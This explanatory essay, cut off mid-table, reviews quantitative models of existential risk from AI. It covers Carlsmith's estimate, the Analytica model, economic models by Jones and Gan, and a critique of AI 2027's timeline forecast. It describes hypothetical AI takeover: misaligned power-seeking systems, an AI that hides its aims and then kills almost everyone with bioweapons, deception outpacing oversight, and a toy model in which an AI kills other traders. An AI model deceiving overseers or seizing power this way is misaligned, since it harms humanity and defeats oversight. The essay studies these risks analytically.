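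Carlsmith gives reasons for each credence but uses no formula to turn them into numbers. For step 1 he relies on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by colleagues' research and expert opinion. He puts step 3 below 50% partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless the systems hide them. At step 5 he notes that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human control. He says he hasn't thought much about step 6.

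Carlsmith gave steps 3 and 5 his lowest probabilities, 40 per cent each. A reader who raises both to 80 per cent and leaves the other steps unchanged gets a final estimate of about 21 per cent, four times his, while one who lowers both to 20 per cent gets 1.3 per cent. When Carlsmith tested low and high values for all the steps, his results ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also admits that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind.

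In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the steps. Faster AI progress alone could not explain the increase within the six-step model, because even if steps 1 and 2 were certain, the other four would give 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9 per cent. He must have become more pessimistic about one of the later steps, or have given more weight to catastrophes that don't follow the six steps, for which he had originally added only a percentage point or two. Companies are now spending heavily on AI agents, which makes steps 1 and 2 look much likelier than they did in 2021, but raising those two probabilities can at most double the original estimate.

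It is hard to know what evidence would count against Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate. He chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified, but he also says that he has not worded the premises precisely enough to "forecast" in the sense that prediction markets require. Someone who estimated 0.01 per cent would expect to reach 2070 without a catastrophe, and so would someone who estimated 5 per cent. The intermediate steps are easier to check. People would notice a trillion dollars of damage, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that researchers can investigate sooner, for example that some systems will know that they are AIs and whether they are in training or in use. Evidence on these claims could change the final estimate a lot, but how much would depend on somebody's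 judgement of what the evidence implies.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid this style of reasoning altogether. He calls its characteristic mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass, gave each a probability of 50 per cent, and concluded that Trump had about a 2 per cent chance. Once Trump had passed the first four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets gave him 74 per cent, and he won the nomination.

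Yudkowsky finds three errors in reasoning like this. First, when people imagine the early stages coming true, they don't revise their estimates for the later ones enough. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, and so more likely to survive the fifth. Second, people forget that there may be other routes to the same result. Third, they are reluctant to give extreme probabilities, which allows a sceptic to drive any answer towards zero by listing more stages. If six steps each have a true probability of 90 per cent, the product is 53 per cent, but a cautious person who puts each at 80 per cent will get 26 per cent.

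Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes this criticism of Carlsmith's report. Soares put the chance of catastrophe at 77 per cent using a three-step version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. He then filled in the six-step version off the cuff and got about 69 per cent, which he took as a sign that the longer chain had lowered his answer. He also objects to Carlsmith's choice of which outcome to break into steps. Carlsmith lists conditions that must all hold for humanity to lose, but one could equally list conditions that must all hold for it to survive: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50, 75 and 60 per cent would conclude that humanity has only a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

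Carlsmith answers that some events do require many things to happen. For example, nobody should give a high probability to being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. An argument should be split where it naturally divides, and he thinks three steps is close to the minimum for this one: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. He doubts that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, because a mediocre research community might still solve an easy version of the problem.

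Yudkowsky called the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he could see only one likely route to revival. He concedes that his first version had too many categories of "other" failure, which together came to 75 per cent. But he thinks that breaking a problem into steps generally helps, and points out that businesses predict what share of people will become customers by estimating the share who get through each stage. A comment under a repost of Yudkowsky's essay quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting tournament, who wrote in a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page that the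 project's top forecasters used the technique all the time.

The business comparison is less helpful to Carlsmith than to Kaufman's general point, because a company can count how many visitors reach each page, but there is no similar data on misaligned superhuman planners. Yudkowsky's evidence is also thin. Events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen, so one surprising nomination can't show that the method usually gives answers that are too low. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which the answer is too high. Suppose someone lists ten separate ways that AI could kill everybody and gives each 5 per cent, because a smaller number would sound dismissive. If the ways are independent, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent. If the right figure were 2 per cent each, the chance would be 18 per cent.

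Judging by Soares's own numbers, most of his disagreement with Carlsmith is about AI rather than the format. Going from three steps to six lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, while his estimate and Carlsmith's differ by more than seventy. The format may have a larger effect on someone who is less sure to begin with.

### The Analytica version

In 2023 Modelling Transformative AI Risk, a research project, turned Carlsmith's six steps into an interactive model in Analytica. Users set the probability of each step with a slider and compare their answers with those of the reviewers Open Philanthropy had recruited to criticise the report. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* had asked the reviewers for "rough subjective probabilities" of claims that it acknowledged were imprecise. The median reviewer's answers implied about a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe, but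 answers varied enormously, and a few reviewers left some probabilities blank because they were reluctant to accept the six steps.

The builders made two additions. One accounts for what they call the outside view, which is how earlier claims of a similar kind have turned out. For example, predictions of extinction have a poor record, while species that faced a more intelligent newcomer have often done badly. The user decides how much weight to give these comparisons relative to the six steps. If the steps give 9 per cent and the outside view gives 1 per cent, a simple weighted average is 5 per cent with equal weights and 7 per cent if the steps get three times the weight. Participants in a workshop on the model had reasons for favouring equal weights, but no data from which to calculate the right ones.

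The other addition replaces each single probability with a spread of possible values, based on how much the reviewers disagreed. Oddly, when the builders start from Carlsmith's figures and increase the spread, the median estimate of the risk drops from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, even though knowing less about AI does not make it safer.

A case with two steps shows why this is an illusion. If both steps have a probability of exactly 0.5, the product is 0.25. If each probability could instead be 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, independently of the other, the four equally likely products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. The median falls to 0.09, but the mean is still 0.25 because the one very bad possibility balances the three milder ones. The mean is what someone needs when deciding what to do.

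The same case shows why it matters whether the steps are correlated. If a single fact about the world makes both steps 0.1 or both 0.9, the product is either 0.01 or 0.81, and its mean rises to 0.41. In general, the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, which the Analytica model leaves out. The reviewers' answers were positively correlated for thirteen of the fifteen pairs of steps, so a reviewer who was pessimistic about one step was usually pessimistic about others. This correlation is between opinions in a small group, not between events, but it probably helps to explain why the distribution fitted to the reviewers' answers has a median below 1 per cent, while the reviewers' own median was 9 per cent.

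Workshop participants also found a problem with step 4. An AI that people had willingly given money and authority might take over without first doing a trillion dollars of damage. Drawing the steps as a diagram makes it easier to notice a route that bypasses one of them.

### A market in which one trader can kill the others

An economics-style model posted on the forum LessWrong quotes Cowen's challenge and answers it in his own discipline's notation. It begins with a standard model of exchange. There are n consumers and m goods, nobody produces anything, and everybody always wants more. Consumer i starts with an amount eᵢⱼ of good j, ends up with xᵢⱼ, and faces a price pⱼ. Each consumer picks the best bundle that they can afford, so that

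Σⱼ pⱼxᵢⱼ = Σⱼ pⱼeᵢⱼ.

Prices adjust until the total amount that people want of each good equals the total that exists. The author then makes consumer 1 a superintelligent AI and gives it one more choice, k. If k is 0 it trades like everybody else. If k is 1 it kills the other consumers and takes their goods. Its budget becomes

Σⱼ pⱼx₁ⱼ = (1 − k) Σⱼ pⱼe₁ⱼ + k Σᵢ Σⱼ pⱼeᵢⱼ.

An AI that starts with a tenth of everything can obtain a tenth of everything when k is 0, and all of it when k is 1. The theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI.

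The author admits that adding k feels almost like cheating, and the result is built into the second equation, which assumes that killing humans uses none of the AI's resources and always succeeds. The result may change if an attack can fail. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability q and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. Peaceful trade would bring the AI goods worth 40, and owning everything would bring it 100. An AI that maximises its expected wealth will then attack only if q is above 0.4. One reader of the post objected that living humans could go on making things that the AI wants. If killing them reduces the prize to 60, q has to be above two-thirds. The original model sets q to 1 and leaves out production, and a sceptical economist would want arguments for both choices.

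The author uses this as a toy model and asks objectors whether they think AI will be unable to kill everyone, developers will choose its goals well, or AI systems will not pursue goals in this way at all. The author is fairly optimistic about giving AIs goals that they can satisfy without violence, which would mean dropping the assumption that the AI always wants more. Setting out the assumptions makes it harder to reject the argument without saying which assumption is wrong, though it does not make catastrophe any more probable.

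### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value that American government agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to a person, more than a year's output per head of about $85,000. If the danger lies ten or twenty years ahead, people could sensibly spend 5 to 10 per cent of their income each year to remove it, or less if the money removes only part of it. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to COVID, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent.

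In the model, a typical person has an income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of their life, and β discounts the future. The best choice is the point at which another dollar of consumption and another dollar of safety are worth the same. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, this can be rearranged as

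s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and v is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests deliberately low values of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, which give 1.8 per cent of GDP.

For the full calculation he needs to say how spending reduces risk. He assumes that some of the danger is beyond anyone's power to remove and that the rest shrinks exponentially as spending grows:

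δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

The risk with no spending, δ₀, is 1 per cent over ten years in the baseline. The removable share, φ, is half. The term αN measures how effective the spending is, and Jones chooses it so that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The results vary a good deal with these choices.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
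|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk with no spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk with no spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs.

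Those zeros matter more than the average because they show how much the recommendation depends on the assumed risk. With the other values at their baseline, Jones's equations recommend spending nothing if the risk is below about 0.25 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1 per cent can therefore accept the whole model and spend nothing, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent should want to spend more than most countries spend on health care. The model can't be used to settle which of them is right, because the probability of extinction is one of its inputs. Jones chose 1 per cent as a conservative baseline, citing a survey in which the median AI researcher said 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

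Jones models a decision about spending on safety, whereas Cowen asked for a model of how the world ends. Economists could dispute the $10 million figure with evidence about the risks that people accept for higher wages. The assumption about how well the spending works is much harder to correct with evidence, because nobody can observe an extinction risk falling from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, as it does in the baseline. Jones does show that large spending on safety can be justified without any concern for distant generations, provided that the risk is near 1 per cent and money can reduce it.

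In 2024 he had examined the related question of how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth accepting if AI raised economic growth to 10 per cent a year. He was surprised to find that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer. In 2025 Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner published a broader framework for weighing AI's benefits against existential risk.

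### A model from November 2026

The newest model has the most machinery. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies whether two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens given that it hasn't happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S).

F is how capable the best AI is and Ḟ is how fast it is improving. The first term is the danger of having a system that capable in use, and the second is the danger of moving to a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. In Gan's baseline, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 per cent. Adding up the hazard over time gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of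 1 per cent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or a probability of about 11 per cent.

If nobody slows down, the model gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during the eighteen months in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan took this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and set the scale of the hazard so that the equations would reproduce it. He did the same with a figure of 40 per cent for a world with strict safety rules. Both figures are therefore assumptions rather than the forecast that Cowen wanted. Gan describes them as features of a scenario, not estimates of risk, and also reports results for a starting figure of 25 per cent.

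The model's main result is how long a pause can last. Both countries keep acquiring computer chips during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. In the baseline, a country six months behind would need twelve months to reach the frozen frontier if it started cheating when the pause began, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in. Its rival therefore has less time to respond as the pause goes on, and preventing cheating takes more monitoring. On Gan's assumptions, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about nineteen months. Halving the cost of monitoring could extend the agreement to nearly thirty-two months, while doubling it would leave neither country with a reason to sign.

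Some of the inputs can be observed. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the country in second place gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If a country that lost access to those ideas kept up anyway, his timeline would be wrong. He also assumes the values that each government places on winning, cheating and surviving, which would be harder to check.

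*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a more modest claim for its formula, describing it as "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate or causal proof". The formula amounts to P(E and C) = P(C) × (1 − Q), where C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E is a permanent loss of humanity's future, and Q is the chance of avoiding that loss if the catastrophe happens. For instance, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 90 per cent chance of then avoiding permanent loss give a result of 1 per cent. Carlsmith's multiplication is also an identity, provided each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The doubtful part is always the numbers, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is still no standard method for estimating them.

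### Forecasts and organised judgements

Cowen called one small simulation cool, but not actual evidence. In it, AI systems become better aligned for a while, until their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them and alignment collapses. The simulation's builder agreed that it was too simple to be strong evidence.

Users of the prediction site Manifold could also bet on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge by 15 October 2023 that somebody had developed an "actual mathematical model" of existential risk from AI. One reader thought the Analytica model might qualify. Cowen is not known to have acknowledged that model or any other by the deadline, so under its terms the market should have resolved NO. The outcome depended on Cowen's opinion, and a bettor could have predicted it without any view on the quality of the models.

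Still, he had a point, because none of these is a predictive model of AI catastrophe. Cotra and Roodman made testable forecasts, but about progress and growth. Some of Gan's model can be tested in the same way, but not the part about catastrophe. The power-seeking theorems and the LessWrong model show how a motive for takeover could arise. Jones works out what follows from a probability taken from elsewhere. Carlsmith and the Analytica team do produce a probability of catastrophe, by combining people's judgements about its parts.

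Organised judgements can still be useful, as the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares shows. In the three-step version, they differ modestly on whether the technology will arrive by 2070 (65 per cent for Carlsmith, 85 for Soares), more on how hard it will be to make safe (35 and 95), and most on whether humanity will lose control if people deploy unsafe systems (20 and 95). A reader who knew only their overall estimates, 5 and 77 per cent, would not know which evidence to look for. The separate steps show that research on how well people could contain a misbehaving system matters more to this disagreement than another forecast of AI progress.

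The Analytica team cites a precedent from California, where environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After analysts built a model of the options, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan, and the state legislature made it law almost unanimously. The same success is less likely with AI, because the parties in California could study actual platforms and fish. It may also be unreasonable to want equations for every part of the problem. A defender of the Analytica model pointed out that physicists can calculate how a nuclear bomb works, but nobody has a mathematical model of whether Iran's leaders will decide to build one, so governments ask experts and run war games instead.

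## AI 2027, a story with a forecasting model behind it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known attempt to back a scenario with a quantitative forecast. It describes month by month how a fictional US company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems to speed up its own AI research. In March 2027 the company has a system that can do all the work of its best programmers, faster and more cheaply, and by the end of the year AI systems have done enough of the research to produce a superintelligence. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. In the race ending, the AI hides its aims through a few years of prosperity, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes this ending in arguing against Scott Alexander.

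AI 2027 stated that its goal was "predictive accuracy", but its authors didn't think the events of the story were more likely than not to happen by 2027. They chose 2027 as the most likely single year. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the programming milestone was 2028, meaning he thought there was an even chance of reaching it by then. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, had a median of 2030. In November 2025, the authors added a note on the difference to the front page to prevent misunderstandings.

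Five research supplements accompany the story. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Two other supplements cover how quickly progress would accelerate after that and what goals such systems might have. The timeline model doesn't estimate whether an AI would turn against people or succeed if it did, so even if its dates were exactly right, the deaths in the story's race ending would still depend on arguments in prose.

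### How the timeline model works

The simpler of the forecast's two methods starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR timed people on a set of software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In early 2025 the longest horizon of any model was about 15 minutes. It had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and roughly every four months in the most recent data.

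Lifland and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic then proceed as follows:

1. They start at 15 minutes and assume that the next doubling takes about 4.5 months.
2. They choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland ten years.
3. They choose the shape of the curve. Doublings that take a constant time get about 45 per cent of the probability, doublings that become quicker get another 45, and doublings that slow down get the rest.
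4. They find the date at which the curve reaches the required horizon, and add some months for the system to become cheap and fast.
5. They bring the date forward, on the assumption that better AI will speed up AI research.
6. They repeat all this many times with inputs drawn at random, which gives a spread of dates.

The controversial part is the accelerating curve in step 3, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

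4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are. Turned round, the formula gives the horizon after t months as

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

which becomes infinite when t reaches 45. After that it gives complex numbers, which mean nothing here.

The forecast date depends mostly on the choice of curve. At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder is about ten doublings above 15 minutes and Lifland's is a little over sixteen. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the thresholds are 45 and 73 months away, more than two years apart. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, they are 29 and 37 months away. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but on this accelerating curve the difference moves the date by less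 than eight months. Changing the 10 per cent figure moves it much more. With 5 per cent the curve becomes infinite after 90 months, and with 15 per cent after 30. The original model treated 10 per cent as a known constant, and Lifland gave it a range only in a revision the following month.

### Titotal's critique and the authors' corrections

The fullest criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) goes through the write-up and about 300 lines of code. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replied first in a comment and then at length in late 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

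One complaint is that the accelerating curve hardly depends on how capable AI is today. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. By the formula above, that change adds about 36 doublings but delays Jurkovic's milestone by only fifteen months. The authors reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a good answer to the nanosecond case, but it also means that the forecast depends heavily on the present doubling time, which the authors took from a few recent data points.

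Titotal also found little justification for the curve. One argument in the write-up was that companies now release their models sooner after training them. But if the delay has fallen from seven months to one, release dates make recent progress look faster than it was, which counts against the curve. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The authors' main defence of the accelerating curve is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no longest task it could do. If anyone builds such an AI at a finite date, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. Titotal doesn't accept that horizons should ever become infinite. Even someone who does needs a further argument for when the curve starts to bend and how sharply. Lifland tried to estimate this from his own experience of coding projects,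 without first checking what his answers implied. He estimated that each doubling would take about 7 per cent less time than the one before between hours and weeks, and 30 per cent less between weeks and years. He kept a single rate of reduction because he found no better function that was equally simple. The authors now say they should have given the accelerating curve a weight of more than 45 per cent.

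The clearest error was in step 5. Lifland's settings had AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 by the time of the superhuman coder, and the code interpolated between them. Titotal extended the calculation back to 2022 and got a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools slowed research that year. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1. Halfway to the milestone, the intended factor is 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9, but the code used √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Correcting this error alone delays the median date by nine months.

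The authors preferred a second method, which starts with RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds time for the abilities it omits. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. Titotal found that the code instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, some of them well outside the fitted range. Titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up did list the dates. The authors say the curve informed their judgement, but they essentially agree that the RE-Bench step served no purpose. They blame the problem partly on lack of time and have dropped the step.

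A graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo shared as new AI models came out also had problems. They had said the new results seemed to fit the prediction, but the graph was not produced by the forecasting model. Its caption gave the reduction per doubling as 15 per cent, whereas the model used 10, and the graph omitted the two earliest data points, which would have made the fit look worse if included. The authors later found a coding error in the curve as well, and apologised. They add that the model's actual central path was lower in 2025 than the curve on the graph, so plotting the right one would have made the new results look like stronger support.

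Titotal's broadest objection is that METR had only eleven data points, and very different curves can pass near them. Titotal draws six such curves without endorsing any.

| Assumption about progress | Reaches a 1.5-month horizon | Reaches a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
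| The faster pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Progress speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at ten hours | never | never |

The authors liked this part and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. On Lifland's settings, the corrections and a few small improvements the authors made moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. Counted from April 2025, the median wait nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30.

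Titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on a model that has neither a strong theoretical justification nor a good fit with past data, and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI 2027 authors answer that nobody can avoid forecasting AI progress. Someone who decides to go to law school, for example, is already assuming that AI won't make the degree worthless within a few years. The authors also argue that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", and that a plan that is robust to uncertainty has to work if powerful AI comes soon. They are right that such choices involve an implicit forecast. But a model improves on intuition only if its structure adds information, and the accelerating curve was itself largely an intuition about how hard long tasks are. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that defends using such work, calls Titotal's critique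 "phenomenal". Its author had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to roughly zero when trying out the code.

### Would a journal have caught the errors?

Cowen's call for AI 2027 to go through a journal was a response to titotal's critique, which he praised as excellent in a blog post headed "Modeling errors in AI doom circles". The suggestion baffled Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI. He didn't see why the critique showed the need for a journal when it was already public, the AI 2027 team had welcomed it and was acting on it, and the field seldom waits for journals. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, he thanks titotal for the substance but objects to the word "bad" in the title and argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

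A commenter replied that Mowshowitz had misunderstood what peer review is for. An independent editor would have obtained this kind of criticism from anonymous referees before publication, and then judged whether the authors had dealt with it. Instead, the authors chose which points to accept. Few readers of the scenario will ever read the critique, and most can't check the method themselves, so pages of supplementary analysis may lead them to trust the scenario more than they should. Peer review also doesn't stop anyone from criticising a paper afterwards.

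The commenter's point about readers is the strongest one. AI 2027 had extensive informal review, and its authors say that hundreds of people commented on drafts, but the error in step 5 remained. They admit that they didn't check how the model performed on past years before publishing, and say they would have found the mistake if they had. A referee could easily have asked for that check, though many referees never run an author's code. But a year in review would have delayed publication until after the first events the scenario predicts, in mid-2025. An informal compromise might have been to pay somebody like titotal to look for faults before publishing the story with the code, since the eventual bounties cost only $1,000.

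### The record up to November 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts, found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would reach 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, including that AI agents would impress in demonstrations and prove unreliable in practice, but still begin to change programming.

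METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the mistaken graph. The first result supports the model, but it is little evidence for the accelerating curve. Nine months from the start, the formula for that curve gives a horizon of 65 minutes and constant doubling gives 60, and METR's measurements are too noisy to distinguish the two.

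The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. Some of the increase may come from a change in what was counted, because the group dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a clear miss on SWE-bench. The update also lists predictions that failed. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, the leading American companies had weaker security than the story describes, and a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI had not changed.

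FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had produced their own versions of the model, gave a median of 2032 for the superhuman coder, later than Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic expected. It reports that all three moved towards its position during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" to earlier dates early in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

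By then the group had replaced the original model. The new version starts its simulation in 2012, so that anyone can compare it with the past, and it accounts for software research becoming harder as the easy improvements run out. In August 2026 the group also stopped relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. It now preferred to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date in the spring of 2028. Extrapolations from revenue and time horizons gave him almost the same date, which made him more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the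 inputs to all three, and the group concedes in a footnote that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the world five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. They now expect AI that surpasses the best human researchers at AI research to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

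Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts METR's report but not the forecast. He points out that the report covers the automation of AI research and has no evidence on whether this leads to AI that outperforms experts at everything else. He also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic staff had reported in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a factor of 7 would mean the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI. A survey at OpenAI implies a factor of about 1.3, but it compared the newest models with an older one, so it understates the gain over having no AI.

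AI 2027 has done well compared with other forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts, the public and especially superforecasters had expected too little. AI 2027 overestimated progress, but by a fairly modest amount. This record covers capabilities and revenue over less than two years, and the scenario's most extreme events are still in the future.

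### What the model added

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and a video about the scenario has had millions of views. Titotal suspects that people took the scenario seriously because it combined a compelling story with apparently rigorous research, and reports seeing people base life decisions on it. The authors say that the scenario went viral but the timeline model did not. Nobody has compared readers who saw the model with readers who saw only the story, and a detailed story can persuade without equations. There is better evidence that measurements persuade people who already follow the subject. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many of them revising their forecasts within two weeks of METR's report.

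The story depended only loosely on the model. When the corrections nearly doubled the expected wait, the authors lowered their probability for 2027 but still called it a plausible year and left the plot unchanged. A 30 per cent chance is enough to justify a scenario, and perhaps 10 per cent is too, so it is hard to say what model result would have led them to withdraw it.

Critics gained more from the model. If AI 2027 had been only a story, a sceptic could have called March 2027 too early, and the argument would probably have stopped there. Because the code was published, titotal could find a mistake that shifted the forecast by nine months and show that an unexplained 10 per cent largely determined the date. This is close to the benefit Cowen said a model would bring, though it applies only to the arrival of the technology.

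Having a forecasting model also helped the authors notice when they were wrong. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive settings of their newer model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. If METR's estimate is right, the model they had spent a year improving was less accurate on this point than the story they wrote in 2025. They have since looked for the fault but have not reached a firm conclusion.

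## How far a model of an unprecedented event can be trusted

The AI Futures Project found faults in its timeline model partly because new measurements of AI systems kept arriving. A model of an event that has never happened can't be corrected this way, so anyone deciding whether to rely on it has to ask how likely it is to be wrong and how great the danger would be if it were.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

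Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue that readers shouldn't adopt this figure as their own credence, because it holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

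Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it does. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in ten million. This is a hundred times the reported risk, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The table shows what happens with other numbers. The third row is Ord and colleagues' own example, and the rest are invented.

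| Reported risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
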